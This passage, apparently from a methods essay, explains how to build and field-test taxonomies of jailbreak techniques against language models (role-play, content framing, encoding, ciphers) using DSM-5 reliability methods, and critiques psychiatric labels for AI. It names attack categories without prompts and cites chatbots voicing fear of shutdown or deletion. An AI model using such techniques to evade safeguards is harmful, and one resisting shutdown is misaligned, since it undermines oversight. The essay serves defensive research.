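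The wording of the test is a bigger problem. One description had a chatbot "expressing fear of deletion", and one of the options was Existential Anxiety, defined as "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted". Another described a "malicious twin persona", and an option referred to a "malicious 'evil twin' persona". Participants could often match phrases without making a diagnosis. They also chose from only three disorders instead of 32, and could not answer that there was no disorder. That answer would have fit at least one case, in which an ordinary caching bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations.

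*Psychopathia Machinalis* therefore borrowed psychiatry's labels and the format of its manuals, but only a weak version of its methods. Clinicians in the DSM-5 trials had to work out a diagnosis from an interview with a real patient. Watson and Hessami do call their study preliminary, expect categories to overlap or merge, and list larger tests among the next steps. A preliminary study is reasonable for a first vocabulary, but it doesn't support their conclusion that the experts' kappa shows the scheme to be "robust and consistent".

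Jeong's *M-CARE* sorts failures by cause rather than by symptom. Two models may both invent facts, one because of errors in its training data and the other because its instructions push it to answer even when its confidence is low, and they need different remedies. The evidence for *M-CARE* is thin, as Jeong acknowledges. Eight of its 20 cases come from a single AI agent, one group documented all 20, and nobody has independently replicated any of them. Four of the disorders came from that same agent and may be aspects of one problem.

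Psychiatry's field trials show that written criteria do not ensure that two independent clinicians will reach the same diagnosis. The companion paper, *Model Medicine* (2026), asserts that the structure of its DSM-III-style criteria "ensures" this agreement.

Schulz and Scheuber borrowed the methods instead. In one study they examined, GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and as less anxious after then reading a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers to predict how a person who read the same texts would score, and the models predicted the size and direction of both changes. GPT-4's answers may therefore show only that it had learned from human writing how anxious people fill in questionnaires.

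They then audited 43 studies, 31 of which applied a psychiatric term to a machine. None of the studies of models trained on text included a test to rule out this explanation. The same doubt applies to the "fear of deletion" case, in which Google's LaMDA, a chatbot trained on human writing, told an engineer that being turned off "would be like death". If other models predicted a similar answer when shown the engineer's questions, the conversation would be poor evidence that LaMDA had any disorder.

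## How to build and field-test an attack taxonomy

Researchers in information systems and software engineering have published methods for building taxonomies, and psychiatrists have published methods for testing diagnoses. An attack taxonomy needs both kinds of method, because most of the building methods end before anyone outside the design team has tried to use the categories.

In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and concluded that people in their field built them largely ad hoc. In their proposed method, designers first choose a "meta-characteristic", the single basis from which every category must follow. They then alternate between reasoning from theory and sorting real examples until the taxonomy meets a list of conditions. Some conditions are objective,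 such as having at least one example in every category and no merges or splits in the last round. Others, such as being concise, are matters of judgement. None requires two people to sort the same examples and compare the results, so a designer working alone could meet them all. MLCommons adapted this method for its eleven stages.

In *Taxonomies in software engineering*, Usman, Britto and colleagues (2017) reviewed 270 studies and found that the most common way to validate a taxonomy (46%) was to illustrate it with examples. Most of the studies did not explain in enough detail how to classify a case. Usman and colleagues proposed a method that ends with a validation phase, but Kaplan, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies*, point out that this phase had no metrics. Kaplan and colleagues propose having several users classify the same objects, then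 comparing the users' answers with each other and with those of experts.

The procedure below combines these methods with those of the DSM-5 field trials. The right-hand column adapts the published steps to attacks. These adaptations are inferences and still need testing.

| Step | Published basis | Inference for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the purpose and the unit | Nickerson and colleagues; Usman and colleagues | Test the taxonomy on the same unit that people will count |
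| Write a codebook | Maple and colleagues | Add a rule for composites and an "unclassifiable" option |
| Draw cases | DSM-5 trials | Exclude every prompt and template that helped to build the scheme |
| Have outsiders label them independently | DSM-5 trials; Kaplan and colleagues | Recruit coders from several organisations |
| Publish the confusion table | None of these methods requires it | Show which labels coders confuse, and in which direction |
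| Revise and retest | Nickerson and colleagues; Kaplan and colleagues | Use new cases and new coders, and limit the number of rounds |
| Test validity | Usman and colleagues, in outline | Write down predictions before seeing results |
| Maintain versions | Usman and colleagues, in outline | Keep old labels and relabel old cases |

### Purpose, unit and codebook

Nickerson and colleagues derive the meta-characteristic from the taxonomy's purpose, and the purpose from its users. In their example, a taxonomy for technically minded buyers would sort computers by processing power, while one for other buyers would sort them by what people can do with them. Attack taxonomies also have different users. A developer choosing filters needs to know how a prompt was constructed. A team counting incidents from news reports needs categories it can apply without seeing the prompt, so the two probably can't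 share the same lowest-level categories.

A team that prefers facets to a single tree can follow the same steps, because Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with mutually exclusive values. These dimensions are close to what psychiatrists and attack researchers would call facets.

The unit of classification could be a prompt, a template, a conversation or an incident. Maple and colleagues built their taxonomy by sorting reusable classes of attack, such as a template that works repeatedly, but they expect users to apply it to individual prompts. That is a different task, because a prompt from a company's logs lacks the explanation of how it works that accompanies a published attack. If people will be labelling prompts, the field trial should therefore use prompts.

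For each leaf, Maple and colleagues wrote a definition, cues for including and excluding cases, and at least one standard example. An entry for personas might read:

- Definition: the text asks the model to answer as a character.
- Include: named characters, and descriptions such as "a retired burglar".
- Exclude: stories in which the model is only the narrator.
- Boundary: if the user claims a special role but gives the model none, record claimed authority instead.
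- Evidence: the text of the prompt, without the model's response.

The last line matters because a coder who knows that an attack worked may look harder for a technique. The codebook also needs a rule for attacks that combine techniques, and the simplest is to record every technique that meets its definition. If users insist on one label for the dominant technique, the codebook has to define "dominant" by something coders can see.

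Maple and colleagues avoid catch-all categories, which is sensible because coders could put every difficult case in one. But without one, coders have to guess at those cases. An "unclassifiable" option can solve this if coders must say whether the record lacks information, no category fits, or several fit and no rule determines which to use. The first problem calls for better records, the second for a new category, and the third for a better boundary rule.

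Researchers should count "unclassifiable" as a label when they calculate agreement, because leaving such prompts out can inflate the result. Suppose two coders agree on 140 of 200 prompts, or 70%. If they marked 40 of the disputed prompts unclassifiable and the researchers dropped those prompts, agreement would rise to 140 of 160, or 87.5%, even though the codebook was no better.

### Drawing cases and choosing coders

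The MLCommons team revised its taxonomy until every attack in its collection fitted, so testing it on that collection would reveal little. Test cases should date from after the designers froze the codebook, or come from a source they never used. They should also exclude new copies of old templates, because a coder who recognises an example from the codebook can recall its label without classifying it.

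*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* describes a fair way to sample. Staff at each clinic completed a screening form for every consecutive patient, and the researchers sampled from the resulting list. A company could similarly take every flagged conversation from one week, including failed attacks and harmless messages that the filter flagged by mistake. If it chose interesting examples instead, it would probably get too many clear-cut ones.

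The clinicians who screened a patient could not conduct that patient's diagnostic interviews. Similarly, a person or model could screen prompts for suspected attack techniques to help researchers find enough examples of the rare ones, but the coders should not see the screener's guesses.

A central team ran the DSM-5 trials so that the groups who wrote the criteria would not evaluate their own work. Designers of an attack taxonomy should also have someone else run the trial. They can write the training materials, but they shouldn't answer coders' questions during the trial, since future users will have only the codebook. Coders should be the people who will use the taxonomy, such as security analysts and red-teamers (people who attack models to test them). They should come from several organisations, because colleagues may share an unwritten understanding of "role-play", much as psychiatrists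 in New York shared a broad idea of schizophrenia.

Including some prompts that testers built from known techniques would help reveal errors that both coders make. If both miss the same technique in a prompt, they can agree perfectly even though their labels are incomplete. Researchers can't detect this shared error in prompts from real attackers, because nobody has an answer key for them.

### How many cases a trial needs

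For two coders, a rough formula for the standard error of kappa is:

SE ≈ √(Po(1 − Po) / N) / (1 − Pe)

N is the number of cases. Suppose that the coders are answering one yes-or-no question, with observed agreement (Po) of 0.80 and chance agreement (Pe) of 0.50, so that kappa is 0.60:

| Cases | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | √(0.16 / 64) / 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
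| 256 | √(0.16 / 256) / 0.50 = 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.70 |

Halving the error takes four times as many cases. With 64 cases, the result could mean anything from barely moderate to almost perfect agreement, so a trial that small is suitable only for finding serious faults in a codebook.

The formula assumes the cases are independent. If the 256 prompts are 64 templates with four near-copies of each, and coders treat the copies alike, the trial has only 64 cases' worth of information and the standard error is still 0.10.

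Rare leaves are a bigger problem. A leaf that covers 2% of prompts will appear about five times in a random sample of 256. If both coders use it for 2% of prompts and their kappa for that leaf is 0.60, the standard error is about 0.20, which gives an interval from roughly 0.2 to 1. The standard-error formula is also unreliable with so few examples. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take about 1,000 random prompts, about 20 of which would belong to the leaf.

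Researchers can avoid this by sampling rare leaves deliberately. The DSM-5 team calculated that 50 patients from each diagnostic group would probably keep the standard error below 0.1, however common the disorder was. At 50 prompts per group, the eight MLCommons categories plus a group of other prompts would require 450 prompts, and all seventeen leaves plus an extra group would require 900.

The extra group is essential because screening will miss some role-play prompts. If researchers sampled only flagged prompts, they would never find out whether coders notice the subtler ones. The DSM-5 trials had an "other diagnosis" group at every centre for patients outside the target diagnoses. When a patient fitted several groups, the team usually chose the one that was rarest at that centre. The same rule would work for composite prompts, but only for choosing the sample, since coders would still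 record every technique.

Sampling rare types more heavily changes overall agreement, so researchers have to weight the results. Suppose a screener flags 200 of 10,000 prompts as fragment assembly. Coders label 50 of these and agree on 30 (60%), then label 400 of the other 9,800 and agree on 340 (85%). Agreement across the 450 labelled prompts is 82.2%, but the weighted estimate for all 10,000 is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 85%, or 84.5%. The 60% figure is more useful for rewriting the definition of fragment assembly.

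A small first trial can show where to spend money on the next one. Maple and colleagues treat version 1.0 of their benchmark as a "design study", which estimates how much each part of the process adds to the variation in results. Their labels for safe and unsafe responses seemed to vary less between reviewers than between the models that produced the responses, so they plan to draw responses from more models. Their evidence about reviewers comes mainly from 40 responses, but the approach is sensible. If coders in a taxonomy trial agree on forum prompts but disagree on company logs, more logs will be more informative than a third coder.

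### Three tests of agreement

A coder might disagree with their own earlier label, with another coder who read the same record, or with an investigator who found different evidence. Each possibility needs its own test:

| Test | What people receive | Closest psychiatric design |
|---|---|---|
| Same coder later | A record they labelled weeks or months earlier | Parents rating a child's symptoms twice |
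| Different coders, same record | One saved prompt or finished case file | Two clinicians diagnosing from one recorded interview |
| Different investigators, same incident | The first report of an incident, and access to the logs | Two clinicians conducting separate interviews, as in the DSM-5 trials |

Researchers should run the same-coder test first because it takes little work. If coders often change their own labels, the definitions are probably too vague for different coders to agree on the labels. Researchers should mix the old prompts with new ones so coders are less likely to remember their answers. They can also wait longer between rounds than psychiatrists can, because a saved prompt, unlike a patient, doesn't change.

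The main test for a benchmark is whether different coders classify the same record the same way, since everyone sees the same text. That test isn't enough for incidents, because investigators who search for their own evidence could disagree more, as clinicians do when they interview a patient separately.

To test this, researchers could give two investigators the same initial complaint and identical frozen copies of the logs. The investigators would work separately, within the same time limit. Each would write a case file before choosing labels for it, then label the other's file.

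The exchange shows why they disagreed. Suppose they label 16 of 40 incidents differently, then read both files for each of those incidents. If they agree on how to label each file in 11 of the 16, those disagreements came from differences in what each had found. A checklist of which logs to search might help with these, but better definitions would do little. In the other five, they disagree about how to label the same file, so the codebook needs work.

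### Merging, splitting and retesting

Suppose outside coders label 200 prompts with four options and produce this table. The figures are invented, and content framing means hiding a request in an innocent-looking context:

| | Coder B: role-play | Coder B: content framing | Coder B: encoding | Coder B: unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: role-play | 60 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Coder A: content framing | 5 | 36 | 1 | 2 |
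| Coder A: encoding | 4 | 1 | 58 | 1 |
| Coder A: unclassifiable | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The coders agree on 160 of the 200 prompts, and kappa is 0.71. Of the 40 disagreements, 23 are between role-play and content framing, and coder A chose role-play in 18 of those. Coder A may be counting any fictional story as role-play, while coder B requires the model to play a character. A rule stating whether a story without a character for the model to play counts as role-play could settle that difference.

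Merging the two categories would raise agreement to 91.5% and kappa to 0.83. But merging categories can never lower raw agreement, and a taxonomy with only one category would have perfect agreement, so higher agreement alone does not justify merging them.

Published methods only partly help designers decide when to merge or split categories. Nickerson and colleagues require designers to continue until a round passes without merges or splits, but their stopping conditions don't specify how much confusion justifies a merge. Kaplan and colleagues offer two measures. The first falls when several categories cover the same feature, which suggests merging them. In their example, a taxonomy of mugs has separate categories for coffee, tea and espresso, which all match "suitable for hot drinks". The second measure falls when one category covers several distinct features, which suggests splitting it.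 Both measures depend on how someone matches features to categories, so they don't show whether users confuse the categories or whether the differences matter.

For attacks, a reasonable rule would combine agreement with evidence about how models and defences respond:

| | Attacks in the two categories behave differently | They behave alike |
|---|---|---|
| Coders can tell them apart | Keep both | Merge, unless someone needs the distinction |
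| Coders confuse them | Rewrite the boundary or collect better evidence | Merge |

Taxonomy builders should split a category only if its members behave differently and outside coders can tell the proposed subcategories apart.

Coders often can't distinguish MLCommons's plain and transfer perturbations from the text alone, so the two categories could be merged in incident records. Researchers should first test both kinds of attack against defences to see whether they behave alike. Benchmark builders could keep the distinction in their own records.

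Kaplan and colleagues would repeat the whole evaluation after any change. This is sensible because a new boundary for the role-play category can also move cases into or out of the encoding category. The retest needs new prompts, since the revised rules may fit only the disputes that led to them. It also needs new coders, since the old ones have learned from those disputes.

Researchers should decide in advance how many reliability trials they will run, and publish every result. Suppose a codebook's true kappa is 0.60 and the team will accept it once a trial gives at least 0.70. With a standard error of 0.10, the codebook has about a 16% chance of passing a single trial by luck. If the team keeps revising the codebook without improving it, the chance of passing at least one of five trials is about 58%. With a standard error of 0.05, the chance over five trials falls to about 11%.

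### Validity tests fixed in advance

The DSM-5 team took less care over validity than over reliability. It did not let the groups that proposed new criteria run the reliability trials, but those groups judged the validity of their own diagnoses, using literature reviews and existing data. Designers of attack taxonomies could easily do the same, because almost any result can seem to support a category after the fact.

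A team should publish its predictions about a category before running the experiments that test it. For encoding, it might predict that a filter built on three ciphers will stop at least 60% of otherwise successful attacks that use other ciphers, and no more than 20% of otherwise successful role-play attacks. These figures are only examples, but the team has to choose its own, along with the models, the judge of success and the number of attempts per prompt. It should also say what result would count against the category, such as the filter stopping 60% of both kinds of attack.

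Coders should label the attacks before anyone runs them, and the people who judge responses shouldn't see the labels. Otherwise a coder who saw a cipher succeed might call it encoding, and one who saw it fail might call it role-play. That would make encoding look more successful than role-play even if the two worked equally well.

The order of the tests can be flexible. A team doesn't need excellent agreement before trying a quick experiment on validity, and an early failure could save the team from refining a category it will later drop. But the team shouldn't treat that failure as final if coders disagreed about many of the labels, because mislabelling makes real differences between types look smaller.

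### Versions and old cases

Usman and colleagues' method includes a step for writing guidelines for using and updating a taxonomy. Designers can easily put this step off. *What should I document?* (2019), which used the method to classify knowledge about software documentation, left the guidelines to future work. Usman and colleagues found that people rarely extend or revise software taxonomies.

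Official statisticians have more experience of revising classifications. The United Nations Statistics Division says a classification needs clearly stated objectives, a named organisation to maintain it and a public timetable that lets expert users contribute. A yearly timetable might be too slow for new attacks. MLCommons has a separate rule that lets it add a new attack to its collection after wide press coverage, rapid uptake among practitioners or interest from standards bodies. Taxonomy maintainers could use a similar rule to create a provisional category, which would expire at the next scheduled revision unless the evidence supported it.

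Maple and colleagues' rule against reassigning old cases keeps trends comparable, but it also leaves mistakes in the data. Storing several labels for each case allows corrections without losing that comparability. Each case would keep a permanent identifier, its original record, and every label it has received, along with the codebook version that produced each label. Analysts could then track trends using the old labels, the new ones or both.

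Relabelling every old case may take too much work, but coders can relabel a random sample to estimate what the old counts would be under the new version. Suppose coders using the old version labelled 400 cases as role-play in one year, and the new version moves some of them to content framing. If coders relabel a random 100 of those cases and move 30, the old total becomes about 280 role-play and 120 content framing, give or take about 30. The proportions may differ in other years, so each year needs its own sample.

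The maintainers should publish a new version number whenever a change could affect how a case is classified. Correcting a spelling mistake wouldn't require one, but adding an example might, because coders often learn a category's boundaries from examples.

### Cost, access and model coders

Labelling saved prompts costs little compared with psychiatry's field trials. If each label takes three minutes, two coders need 45 hours for 450 prompts. The DSM-5 trials paid clinicians at least $100 per interview for roughly 4,200 interviews, or more than $400,000 in fees alone. Separate investigations of incidents come closer to that expense. If each takes four hours, two investigators need 512 hours for 64 incidents. Most organisations could afford the first two tests of agreement every year but might have to share the cost of the third.

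Access to prompts may be harder to arrange than funding. For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues published their categories, scoring rules and error rates, but withheld the attack prompts and code because releasing them could help attackers and let developers train models to pass the test. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the evidence under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations. A taxonomy trial could use the same arrangement, with outside coders working on a secure system and the organisers publishing the codebook and confusion table but not the prompts.

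Organisers could also replace the harmful request in each prompt with a harmless one, which would protect coders from disturbing material and make a leak less dangerous. But the replacement might remove a clue to the technique or damage a cipher. To check whether this changes the labels, organisers could have coders label about 50 prompts in both forms, with some coders starting with the originals and others with the altered versions.

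Model coders could label far more prompts than people could, but people would first need to check their accuracy on this task. The MLCommons evaluator's high error rates were for judging whether responses were unsafe, so they don't measure how well a model would identify techniques. Even a seemingly accurate model can badly distort counts of rare leaves. Suppose a leaf covers 2% of prompts, and a model finds 90% of the true examples but also applies the label to 5% of the other prompts. The model will label 6.7% of all prompts with that leaf, more than three times the true share, and only about 27% of those labels will be correct.

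When a model labels the prompts, people should check a random sample of the prompts given each label, including some on which several models agree. They should repeat the check whenever the model, its instructions or the source of the prompts changes. A model that fails the check can still be used to find possible examples of rare techniques for people to label.

### Useful categories without validation

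Nickerson and colleagues aim for useful taxonomies rather than "correct" ones. They suggest that a taxonomy is useful if people use it, which they admit is circular. This test is also too weak for attack categories, because people may use a label only because a benchmark or reporting form requires it. A better test is whether someone can name a decision that would change without the category. A team that maintains a filter for decoding ciphers can easily name one, since it needs to know how many prompts contain ciphers.

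The DSM-5 trials also asked clinicians whether the proposed criteria were useful, and the organisers decided that the results would inform the choice of diagnoses but not settle it. Attack taxonomies need similar room for judgement. A category that passes the agreement tests and supports a decision should stay while researchers test its validity, with the existing evidence and a review date noted. If coders can't apply a category consistently, analysts may still find the term helpful in conversation, but they shouldn't publish counts or success rates for it.

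A category that fails a validity test may need a new name even if its members stay the same. "Mismatched generalization" names a cause, so a group of enciphered prompts shouldn't keep that name if the evidence suggests they work for another reason. The group could be called "contains enciphered text", which describes what a coder can see and remains true even if the prompts work for different reasons. A vendor could still report testing 50 prompts with enciphered text, but it couldn't use that figure to claim it had covered every attack that exploits gaps in safety training.
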